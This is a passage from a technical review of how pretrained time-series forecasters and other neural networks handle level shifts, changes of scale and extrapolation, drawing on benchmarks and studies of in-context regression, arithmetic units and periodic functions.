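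The equivariance proof explains how this can happen, since adding a constant to all the data raises the severity without raising a normalised forecaster's error. Whether this happened in the traffic data is less clear. Both models received 512 past values, which is nearly two days of the speed data and more than five days of the flow data. Every such window includes both rush hours and quiet hours, so the off-peak test selected the easier part of an ordinary day rather than moving the whole window to a new level.

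Absolute errors are also smaller in quiet hours because the values being forecast are smaller. On the San Diego data, Chronos-2's absolute error fell by 34 per cent outside rush hours, but a relative measure of its error rose by 63 per cent. When Bishi and colleagues instead measured accuracy relative to a historical average, the correlation between severity and loss of accuracy disappeared. The loss was still greatest on San Diego weekends, but the Los Angeles sensors no longer counted as a failure.

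Most of the extra error at weekends came on Saturdays. Chronos-2's error was 67 per cent higher on Saturdays than on weekdays, but only 2 per cent higher on Sundays. TimesFM 2.5's error was 34 per cent higher on Saturdays and 10 per cent lower on Sundays. The 128-hour window may explain this. At noon on a Saturday, it reaches back only to early Monday, so it includes no other Saturday or Sunday. By noon on Sunday, it includes the whole of Saturday. The models did not receive the date, so on Saturdays they had little sign that the day would follow a different pattern. The historical average did better than both models at weekends. Bishi and colleagues found that shorter windows did not solve the problem, but they did not try one long enough to include the previous weekend.

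### Shifts in the input alone

*TS-Fault*, a benchmark by Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), seems to reverse the usual ranking, with recurrent networks far more robust than pretrained forecasters. The researchers altered the histories of real series, used 21 models to forecast the next 96 values, and scored the forecasts against the unaltered future values. One type of alteration changes the level, slope, seasonal swing and noise of a series from some point in the history onwards, and removes blocks of values around that point.

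With this scoring, a model loses accuracy if it follows the new level. Zhao and colleagues describe the large errors of the pretrained models as fragility. That description is fair if the shift comes from a broken sensor, but the same forecasts would have been right if the series had changed permanently.

The results also show roughly how far each model's forecasts follow a change in the input. If an alteration moves all of a model's forecasts by some distance, the mean squared error rises by roughly the square of that distance. The last column below uses this to estimate the typical movement, in standard deviations of the data. The estimate assumes the errors were computed on standardised series, as is usual for these datasets, and it combines median increases with average errors, so only the rough sizes are meaningful.

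| Model | Squared error with unaltered history | Median increase | Approximate movement of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.733 | 9% | 0.3 |
| GRU | 0.680 | 26% | 0.4 |
| DLinear | 0.562 | 25,400% | 12 |
| ARIMA | 0.999 | 27,800% | 17 |
| Last value | 1.238 | 27,400% | 18 |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 69,000% | 21 |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 87,200% | 21 |

In a typical case, the end of the history had moved about 18 standard deviations, as measured by a forecast that repeats the last value. The linear models' forecasts moved most of that distance. TimesFM and Chronos went slightly beyond the last value, possibly because they also continued the new slope. The GRU and LSTM forecasts hardly moved.

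This is better evidence for the original claim than the simulation by Lai and colleagues. It covers six datasets, reports errors, and tests recurrent and linear models on the same altered inputs. However, the alterations changed more than the level and affected only part of the window. The networks also made at most ten training passes through the data, and at ordinary levels the GRU was less accurate than simple linear models such as DLinear. The GRU may have learned to forecast little more than an average daily cycle, which would make it insensitive to any change in its input.

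The forecasts of a network stuck at a ceiling three standard deviations above the mean, like the one-unit GRU described earlier, would have moved much further than 0.4. Either these networks had very low ceilings, or their forecasts returned towards the mean. The second explanation seems more likely because the movement is averaged over 96 steps, and even a network at its ceiling for the next step could forecast values near the mean further ahead.

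### Wider gaps and reversed slopes

A fairer way to measure a model's response is to change the history and the future together. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, do this for eight features of real series, including switching between levels. They look for series whose history contains two lasting levels separated by at least four times the local noise. They then widen the gap by a factor of 1.25 to 2 in both the history and the future, without changing when the switches happen.

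The score compares the change in the forecasts, $\Delta\hat y$, with the change in the true values, $\Delta y$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_r (\Delta\hat y_r - \Delta y_r)^2}{\sum_r (\Delta y_r)^2}} .$$

A score of 0 means the forecasts changed exactly as they should have, and a forecast that did not change at all scores 1. At short horizons, TimesFM-3 scored 0.626 and Chronos-2 scored 0.670, averaged over the features. Even the best pretrained models were therefore far from following these changes exactly.

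That is consistent with the equivariance checks, because stretching the gap between two levels usually changes the shape of a window, and normalisation does not undo that change. If every value lies between the two levels, stretching the gap is the same as multiplying the series by the stretch factor $\lambda$ and adding a constant. A normalised forecaster then responds exactly as proved, but it can still score badly. If $a$ is the level that stays fixed, the forecast changes by $(\lambda-1)(\hat y - a)$ and the true value changes by $(\lambda-1)(y-a)$. The score therefore depends only on the original forecast's error relative to the distance of the true values from $a$.

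The pretrained models also responded weakly when Zhang and colleagues made a trend steeper, and a straight line fitted to the history did better than any of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest these models may pull their forecasts back towards the mean, which would also fit the declines from the plateau.

*Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes, 2026) tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 on six artificial patterns. Each model received 200 past values and forecast the next 200. The "regime switch" pattern changes the slope of the series, not its level. The series rises by 1 per step for a fixed number of steps, falls by 1 per step for the same number, and repeats. TimesFM 2.5 stopped reproducing this zigzag when each rise or fall lasted 25 steps or more, and Chronos-2 when each lasted 50 or more.

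Longer stretches also make the zigzag taller, but height alone cannot explain the failures, because both models undo changes of scale. The models may struggle with the length of the stretches or with seeing few reversals, since the history contains only three at 50 steps per stretch. Jander and colleagues say their test cannot distinguish these explanations.

They also found that both models forecast nearly flat lines for AR(1) series, and describe this as overestimating persistence. But their measure of persistence compares the forecast path with a noisy series. A correct AR(1) forecast also settles at the mean, so a nearly flat line is mostly right over 200 steps. It would indicate a problem only if it were at the wrong level. When the AR(1) coefficient was below 0.98, the lines were close to zero, the true mean.

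Jander and colleagues suggest that the models' training data, which consist mainly of trends and cycles, could explain their failures, but they did not test this. The published synthetic training data for TimesFM include trends made of straight pieces, yet TimesFM 2.5 lost track of the zigzag at shorter stretches than Chronos-2 did, which counts against a simple version of this idea.

### Normalisation or training data

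Normalisation alone explains why these models follow a shift once it fills the whole window, but it does not explain why TimesFM-3 followed a jump inside the context. In the shortest series of the Alexandria simulation, 17 of the 24 values came from before the jump, so the average of the context was about 14 below the new level. A forecast at that average would have scored about 4.6. TimesFM-3 scored 0.807, so the network must have raised the forecast nearly all the way from that average to the new level.

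TimesFM-3 presumably learned to handle level shifts in training, but it is unclear from which data, since many real and synthetic series contain them. Ebrahim and colleagues generated new series for their test, so TimesFM-3 could not have memorised them, but it may have trained on other series with the same kind of jump. To look for signs of such training, they compared processes that were about equally hard to forecast. TimesFM-3's advantage over ARIMA was 4 to 6 per cent larger on the three processes that no classical model describes correctly, one of which was the level with a jump. Training on similar series would produce that pattern, but so would ARIMA being the wrong model for those processes.

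Only Bishi and colleagues varied normalisation and training data separately. They used a smaller network, Graph WaveNet, which forecasts traffic by combining information from neighbouring sensors. They trained versions of it on different parts of the San Diego data and tested all of them on weekends. The errors are in vehicles per 15 minutes.

| Forecaster | Training data | Normalisation | Weekend error |
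|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | All weekdays | Fixed | 24.67 |
| Graph WaveNet | All weekdays | Each window's own | 27.85 |
| Graph WaveNet | Some weekdays | Fixed | 29.27 |
| Graph WaveNet | The same amount, weekdays and weekends | Fixed | 15.35 |
| Graph WaveNet | Weekends | Fixed | 15.60 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Its original training only | Each window's own | 23.82 |
| Chronos-2 | Its original training only | Each window's own | 26.14 |
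| Historical average | | | 21.57 |

With the same amount of training data, including weekends cut the error by almost half. Normalising each window increased the error, although it narrowed the gap between weekdays and weekends from 43 to 26 per cent. These figures imply that the weekday error rose from roughly 17 to 22. A model can therefore look more robust to a shift because it has become less accurate on data without the shift.

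In the experiment, training data mattered more than normalisation for this shift, in which the shape of the day probably changes more than the level. Normalisation would have mattered much more for a pure level shift.

Bishi and colleagues also tried to adapt Chronos-2 during the test. They added a small set of weights, learned their starting values on weekdays, and then adjusted them for each window with one training step that used only that window's past values. The method reduced the loss on weekdays by 13 per cent but raised the weekend error from 26.14 to 27.80. They had predicted that it would undo at least 10 per cent of the damage. In the cloud-load experiment by Miao and colleagues, updating did help after a sudden change, but those updates used outcomes observed since the change, whereas the method of Bishi and colleagues never compared its forecasts with outcomes.

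Bishi and colleagues reduced the weekend error to 21.57 by switching forecasters according to the day of the week. They used Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average on weekends, because each had done best on validation data for those days. This method requires knowing beforehand when the pattern will change, which is possible for weekends but not for most level shifts.

Zhang and colleagues further trained Chronos-2, a pretrained forecaster, on pairs of original and altered series covering the features in their benchmark, without changing its normalisation. When they rewarded only the right response to each alteration, the response error on new series fell by 21 per cent, but the ordinary forecast error rose by 12 per cent. When they also rewarded accurate forecasts, the response error fell by 20 per cent and the forecast error by 4 per cent. Training can therefore improve how a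 normalised model responds to changes inside its window without making its forecasts less accurate. The figures cover all the features together, so they do not show how much of the gain came from switching between levels.

Separating the two explanations for level shifts themselves would require training the same large forecaster four times, with and without per-window normalisation, and with and without level shifts in its training data. Each version would then be tested on shifts at several positions inside the context, and on shifts that happened before the context began, so that all of it is at the new level. None of these studies did that. The other tests of TimesFM and Chronos compare finished models that have both the normalisation and the broad training.

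## Evidence on extrapolation from outside forecasting

Neural networks also go wrong outside their training range on tasks unrelated to time series. Xu and colleagues cite two 1992 papers, by Barnard and Wessels and by Haley and Soloway, in which feed-forward networks extrapolated poorly even on simple polynomials. Later researchers tested networks on copying numbers, arithmetic, periodic functions and regression. The right answers in these tests are known exactly, so the tests can help show whether the level-shift failure is part of a wider pattern.

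### Copying numbers and doing arithmetic

The simplest test is to output the input unchanged. Copying the last value is also the best forecast for a random walk. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained 100 networks for each type of hidden unit to copy numbers between −5 and 5, then tested them on whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000. Each network had three hidden layers of eight units and a linear output. The researchers reported the average error for each type as a percentage of the error from always answering zero.

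The error was 98.7 per cent for networks with $\tanh$ units and 16.7 per cent for networks with ReLU units. PReLU, a version of ReLU that learns its slope for negative inputs, lowered this to 2.9 per cent. Networks with no nonlinearity copied almost perfectly. The $\tanh$ error implies that the outputs levelled off at about 6.5 on average, not far above the largest training value. The ReLU networks missed by about a sixth of each number's size, as expected if their outputs continued in a straight line with a slightly wrong slope. A ReLU network can copy any number exactly with two units, because $x = \max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$, but training did not find those weights.

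Browne (2002), in *Representation and Extrapolation in Multilayer Perceptrons*, found that the form of the input also markedly affected whether networks extrapolated on the same copying task.

Recurrent networks did badly on a related problem. Trask and colleagues trained them to add up parts of 10-step sequences, then tested them on 1,000-step sequences, whose totals were far above the training range. The GRU and the LSTM each had a squared error 96 per cent as large as an untrained network's. Unfamiliar inputs were not the problem, because each input was of ordinary size. A GRU with $\tanh$ candidates cannot output totals above a fixed limit, but a plain recurrent network with ReLU units, which has no such limit, still had 86 per cent of the untrained network's error.

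Trask and colleagues addressed this with a layer whose weights tend towards −1, 0 or 1, so that it adds and subtracts its inputs without rescaling them. Their full module, the neural arithmetic logic unit (NALU), adds a second path that multiplies and divides by adding and subtracting logarithms, and a gate that chooses between the two paths. They compared the NALU with small networks on tasks involving $a$ and $b$, the sums of different parts of a list of 100 numbers. The table gives squared errors outside the training range, scaled so that an untrained network has an error of 100.

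| Target | Linear network | $\tanh$ | ReLU | NALU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 0.0 | 43.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $a-b$ | 0.0 | 27.3 | 14.5 | 0.0 |
| $a \times b$ | 29.5 | 26.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| $a/b$ | 52.3 | 35.3 | 17.5 | 0.7 |
| $a^2$ | 25.1 | 46.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| $\sqrt a$ | 20.0 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 0.0 |

The linear network extrapolated perfectly when the target was a sum or a difference, but worse than the ReLU network on the other four targets. The NALU did well because it contains the operations the targets use. It is not a general solution, because it failed at division in the recurrent version of the test. *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (2021) also lists shortcomings in the NALU's architecture, convergence and transparency.

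### Periodic functions

A periodic function stays within a fixed range of values, so a ceiling on a network's output would not explain a failure to extrapolate it. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 units on a sine wave, using inputs between −5 and 5. Outside that range, ReLU networks continued in a straight line and $\tanh$ networks levelled off. They also proved that networks of any depth with these units must do the same far enough outside the training range.

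Their proposed fix was a unit called Snake, which computes

$$x + \frac{1}{a}\sin^2(ax),$$

where $a$ sets the frequency. A plain sine unit goes up and down, which creates many poor solutions in which gradient descent can get stuck. Snake never decreases, so it is easier to train. Ziyin and colleagues proved that a wide enough Snake network can approximate any well-behaved periodic function over the whole number line, and their network continued a sine wave well with $a$ set to 10.

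Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, repeated the test on more signals and found that Snake networks consistently failed to extrapolate, whether or not training could adjust $a$. Training often pushed the frequency up instead of finding the right one. At high frequencies the wave in each unit becomes so small that the unit is nearly a straight line, and a network of such units can fit the training data without learning the period. In the simplest case, they trained a single Snake unit to match another with $a = 1$, starting from values of $a$ between 0.7 and 1.3. Only a small minority of the runs reached 1. The theorem shows that the right weights exist, but gradient descent usually failed to find them, even with one number to learn and a starting value close to it.

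The same paper reports a more encouraging result for a GRU that received recent values of a periodic signal and fed its own forecasts back in. It continued the signal fairly well beyond the training period, for almost the length of that period, although it gradually lost the signal's shape and timing. A GRU that received the time as its input could not continue the signal beyond the training period. Because the signal was periodic, its later values were familiar from training, whereas the later times were new. A level shift removes this advantage because it makes the recent values unfamiliar too.

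The most accurate method that Belcak and Wattenhofer tested trained many small networks, each with its own guess at the period $p$. One part of each network received only the remainder after dividing the time by $p$, so it gave the same output for times one period apart. Another part received the time itself and could follow a trend. The method kept the guesses with the lowest validation error and refined them.

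### Regression from examples in the input

In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the input, while the model's weights stay fixed. In regression, the input, or prompt, is a list of pairs $(x_1, f(x_1)), (x_2, f(x_2)), \dots$ followed by a new $x$, and the model must predict $f(x)$. A pretrained forecaster does something similar when it predicts a new series from its past values. Regression is easier to evaluate, because with enough noise-free examples of a linear function, least squares gives the exact answer at any scale.

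Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on random linear functions of 20 inputs, $f(x) = w^\top x$. They drew the inputs and weights from standard normal distributions and used a new function for every training prompt. With 40 examples, the transformer's squared error, divided by 20, was 0.0006. Training covered 32 million weight vectors, but using the closest of these to a new function would still have given an error of about 0.2. The transformer was therefore computing something from the examples rather than retrieving a function from training.

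It also coped with several changes to the prompts. With noise added to the examples, its error stayed close to that of least squares for most prompt lengths. When all the example inputs shared one pattern of signs and the new input had another, the error rose to 0.004. Changes of scale had more varied effects:

| Multiplied by | Error after scaling the weights | Error after scaling the inputs |
|---|---|---|
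| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

Garg and colleagues call the transformer relatively robust to scaling the weights, though tripling them raised its error 46-fold. Its error was also large when the inputs were a third of their usual size. Saturation cannot explain this, because smaller inputs cannot push a network to its upper limit.

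In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025, revised November 2026) found a much sharper failure. They trained a transformer of the same design on functions of a single input, from straight lines to polynomials of degree six. For straight lines, $f(x) = a + bx$, they drew $a$, $b$ and $x$ evenly from −1 to 1. In testing, they kept the inputs in that range but drew the coefficients from −$\sigma$ to $\sigma$. This multiplies every function value by $\sigma$, so it changes the scale of the examples.

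The first row below gives the transformer's squared error. The other rows, calculated from the same distributions, give the error of always answering zero and of an exact method whose answers are limited to the range −2 to 2, the most extreme values in training.

| Forecast | $\sigma = 1$ | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Always zero | 0.44 | 1.78 | 4.00 | 11.1 | 44.4 |
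| Exact, but capped at ±2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 3.5 | 26.0 |

Least squares stays exact in every column. The transformer's error grows more than 4,000-fold when the coefficients double, and at ten times the scale the transformer does only moderately better than always predicting zero. The curves for higher degrees are similar.

The capped method's errors are surprisingly close to the transformer's. A transformer that solved the regression correctly but could not output values beyond ±2 would show nearly the same sudden collapse in accuracy. The similar errors also fit another observation in the paper, that predictions stop following the target and settle at fixed limits, although similar averages do not prove that the transformer's individual predictions were capped in this way.

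### Two bottlenecks in the transformer

Naim and colleagues trace the limits to two parts of the transformer. One is the normalisation just before the output. Each block of a transformer adds its result to a running vector, so if $X_0$ is the encoded input and $\Phi_\ell$ is the contribution of block $\ell$, the final vector is

$$X_L = X_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Phi_\ell(X_{\ell-1}).$$

This sum can be arbitrarily large even with normalisation inside the blocks, because $X_0$ has no upper limit and passes straight through. But most transformers also normalise $X_L$ before the output layer, and this final normalisation puts a fixed limit on the output.

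The other bottleneck is attention, which gives each position in the prompt a weight and averages them. If the highest attention score among $n$ positions is ahead of all the others by at least $\Delta$, that position gets a weight of at least

$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-\Delta}}.$$

With 81 positions, a lead of 2 guarantees a position only 8.5 per cent of the weight, but a lead of 8 guarantees it 97 per cent. The transformer then uses very few of its examples. Naim and colleagues measured the effective number of positions in use as 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the first layer, this number fell to about 1.8 when they drew the new input from the range −9 to 9.

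That measurement kept the examples in their usual range and moved only the new input outside it. It therefore does not show that attention also narrowed in the coefficient test, where the inputs stayed familiar but the function values grew.

### Controls that did not cure the collapse

If either bottleneck caused the collapse, removing it should help. Naim and colleagues tried this in several ways, retraining the model each time:

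| Model | $\sigma = 1$ | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| No final normalisation | 0.000004 | 0.025 | 5.11 | 35.98 |
| Linear attention | 0.000009 | 0.03 | 3.47 | 29.71 |
| Neither attention nor normalisation | 0.00007 | 0.26 | 7.77 | 41.92 |

The transformer failed in almost the same way without the final normalisation, even though its output then had no fixed ceiling. Switching to linear attention, which leaves out the exponential that lets one position dominate, also made little difference. The model in the last row encodes each example separately, averages the results and passes the average to an ordinary network. It did worst of all despite having neither bottleneck. Both bottlenecks are real, but the collapse does not depend on either. As with the ReLU networks that could not copy numbers, a model's architecture may allow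 large outputs even if training has not taught the model to produce them.

Naim and colleagues also divided the function values in each prompt by the scale of those values, then multiplied the prediction by the same scale, which is the regression counterpart of instance normalisation. This raised the error at the training scale from 0.000009 to 0.10. They report that predictions got worse near the training scale and better far from it, and conclude that function values outside the training range cannot be the whole explanation.

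The equivariance proof suggests instead that rescaling removed the sudden collapse completely but left a model that is inaccurate at every scale, with a squared error of almost a quarter of the average squared target. If the scale factor grows in proportion to the function values, every rescaled prompt is the same at $\sigma = 10$ as at $\sigma = 1$, so the squared error must be $0.10\,\sigma^2$. At twice the scale this is 0.4, worse than the standard transformer's 0.04, and at ten times the scale it is 10, better than the transformer's 27, as reported.

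A hybrid model can follow the scale with less loss of accuracy. Its transformer receives only the inputs and turns each into 16 features. Ridge regression then fits the function values to these features, much as the adaptive recurrent unit refits a linear model for each series. This makes the predictions proportional to the function values. The error was 0.0007 at the training scale and 0.08 at ten times that scale, close to the hundredfold increase that proportionality implies. At the training scale, however, the hybrid's error was still nearly 80 times that of the standard transformer.

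### Why the two studies disagree

The results of Garg and colleagues differ from those of Naim and colleagues partly because Garg and colleagues tested only up to three times the training scale. Much of the drop in performance in the later study occurs beyond that.

The training distributions matter more at small shifts. When coefficients are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, training includes none outside that range. At three times the scale, about 36 per cent of the targets are larger than any that could have appeared in training. Garg and colleagues drew their weights from a normal distribution, which has no such limit. When they tripled the weights, about two thirds of the targets still lay within three training standard deviations of zero.

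An earlier study, *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (Naim, Fouilhé and Asher, 2024), supports this explanation. Naim and colleagues trained a transformer of the same size on straight lines with normally distributed coefficients. Its squared error was 0.0 at twice the training scale, 0.3 at three times and 73.5 at ten times, where always answering zero gave an error of 199. At three times the scale, its error was under 2 per cent of the error from always answering zero, compared with about 15 per cent in the later study. So normally distributed training data delay the collapse without preventing it. However, the number of inputs also differs, from one here to 20 in the later study, and neither group varied both this number and the distribution.

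The two groups also apply different standards. Garg and colleagues compare the transformer with simple methods such as averaging the nearest examples, and conclude that it has learned linear regression "with some generality". Naim and colleagues require accuracy on any function and any input, as least squares would give, and a transformer can outperform the simple methods without meeting that standard.

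Size alone does not explain the failures. When Naim and colleagues trained a transformer on inputs from 0 to 1 and tested it on inputs from −1 to 0, the error rose sharply even though the inputs were no larger in magnitude. They also tested random nonlinear functions of ten inputs. At the training scale, the model's squared error was already 23 per cent of the average squared target. It rose to 79 per cent when they multiplied the targets by ten, and to 77 per cent when they tripled the range of the inputs.

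### Natural shifts

In all these tests the experimenters chose the shift, whereas benchmarks of natural shifts use data from a new place, time or group of people. *Accuracy on the Line*, a 2021 paper by Miller and colleagues, compared image classifiers on familiar data and on data from new sources, such as wildlife cameras at new sites. Models that were more accurate on familiar data were usually more accurate on the new data, and the relationship was nearly linear on a suitable scale. The relationship was weaker for tissue samples from a new hospital and for some artificial distortions. Teney and colleagues later found real datasets on which models that were more accurate on familiar data were sometimes less accurate on new data.

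WOODS, a benchmark for time series such as brain recordings and sensor signals, compared ordinary training with methods designed for out-of-distribution data. Both left a lot of room for improvement. Most of its tasks are classification, so it provides little evidence on whether forecasts follow a level shift.

Among the transformers in the 2024 regression study by Naim and colleagues, those that were more accurate at the training scale also tended to be more accurate far from it. In the later study, however, the hybrid was far less accurate than the standard transformer at the training scale but more than 300 times as accurate at ten times that scale. Accuracy on familiar data may therefore be a good guide to accuracy on unfamiliar data only when the models being compared extrapolate in the same way. A linear autoregression and a GRU extrapolate differently. In the running example, a linear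 model and a network with a low ceiling had almost the same error before the jump.

### Simplicity

One general explanation is that simpler models generalise better because they have fewer ways to go wrong outside the training data. The linear autoregression seems to support this explanation, as do the linear networks that copied numbers perfectly.

The arithmetic tests are evidence against the idea that simpler models extrapolate better. The linear network was the simplest model tested, but it extrapolated products, quotients, squares and square roots worse than the ReLU network. It succeeded only when the target was itself linear.

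Making a network smaller did not help either. In the 2024 study, the error at ten times the training scale was 153 for a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and 65 for one with 18 layers and eight heads. Garg and colleagues found that larger transformers usually performed better under distribution shifts, although they saw no clear trend when they scaled the inputs. Simplicity therefore helps when it restricts the model to the right form, which having few parameters does not ensure.

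### Built-in symmetry

Another explanation is that a model generalises when its design includes a symmetry that matches the shift. Instance normalisation adds a symmetry for level and scale, and the hybrid adds one for the scale of the function values. The networks that estimated a period keep only the remainder after dividing time by that period, so shifting time by a whole period leaves their output unchanged, apart from any trend.

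The clearest support comes from Nadaraya–Watson regression, a crude method that Naim and colleagues included for comparison. It predicts a weighted average of the example values, with more weight on examples whose inputs are close to the new one. Its squared error at the training scale was 0.023, about 2,500 times the transformer's. At ten times that scale, its error was 2.75, about a tenth of the transformer's 27.06. The method does not assume that the function is linear, but its weights depend only on the inputs, so its predictions grow in exact proportion to the function values.

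Building a symmetry into a model protects it only against the shift that the symmetry describes. Even if the hybrid handles large function values well, it may respond badly to unfamiliar inputs, because its features still come from a trained transformer. A model also gets no protection from a symmetry that it can represent but isn't constrained to satisfy, as the Snake networks showed.

By this standard, the linear autoregression in the running example has the symmetry for level shifts only approximately, and its error, a tenth of the shift, is the size of its departure from exact symmetry.

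### Broad training data

The remaining explanation is that broad training turns unfamiliar cases into familiar ones, so the model no longer has to extrapolate. Naim and colleagues tested this by retraining the transformer on straight lines with wider ranges of inputs and coefficients. They again tested it on inputs between −1 and 1.

| Range in training | $\sigma = 1$ | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
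| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| −100 to 100 | 2,218 | 2,472 | 2,093 |

Training on a range of −5 to 5 cut the error at ten times the original scale by 94 per cent, but made the transformer about a thousand times less accurate at the original scale. The error of 2,000 in the last row is tiny compared with the average squared target in that training set, which was about 11 million. The transformer had apparently learned to be accurate relative to large targets, which left it useless for small ones.

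Broad training did not teach the general rule either. For the transformer trained on coefficients from −5 to 5, the error rose from 0.03 to 1.61 as the test coefficients went from 5 to 10. The function values in that test never exceeded 20, while those in training went up to 30. So keeping the function values within the training range was not enough to keep the error low when the coefficients were outside theirs.

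Pretrained forecasters combine broad training with normalisation, which builds in a symmetry under changes of level and scale. The regression results suggest that the two work well together because the training data then only need to cover the different shapes a window can have, such as a jump partway through.
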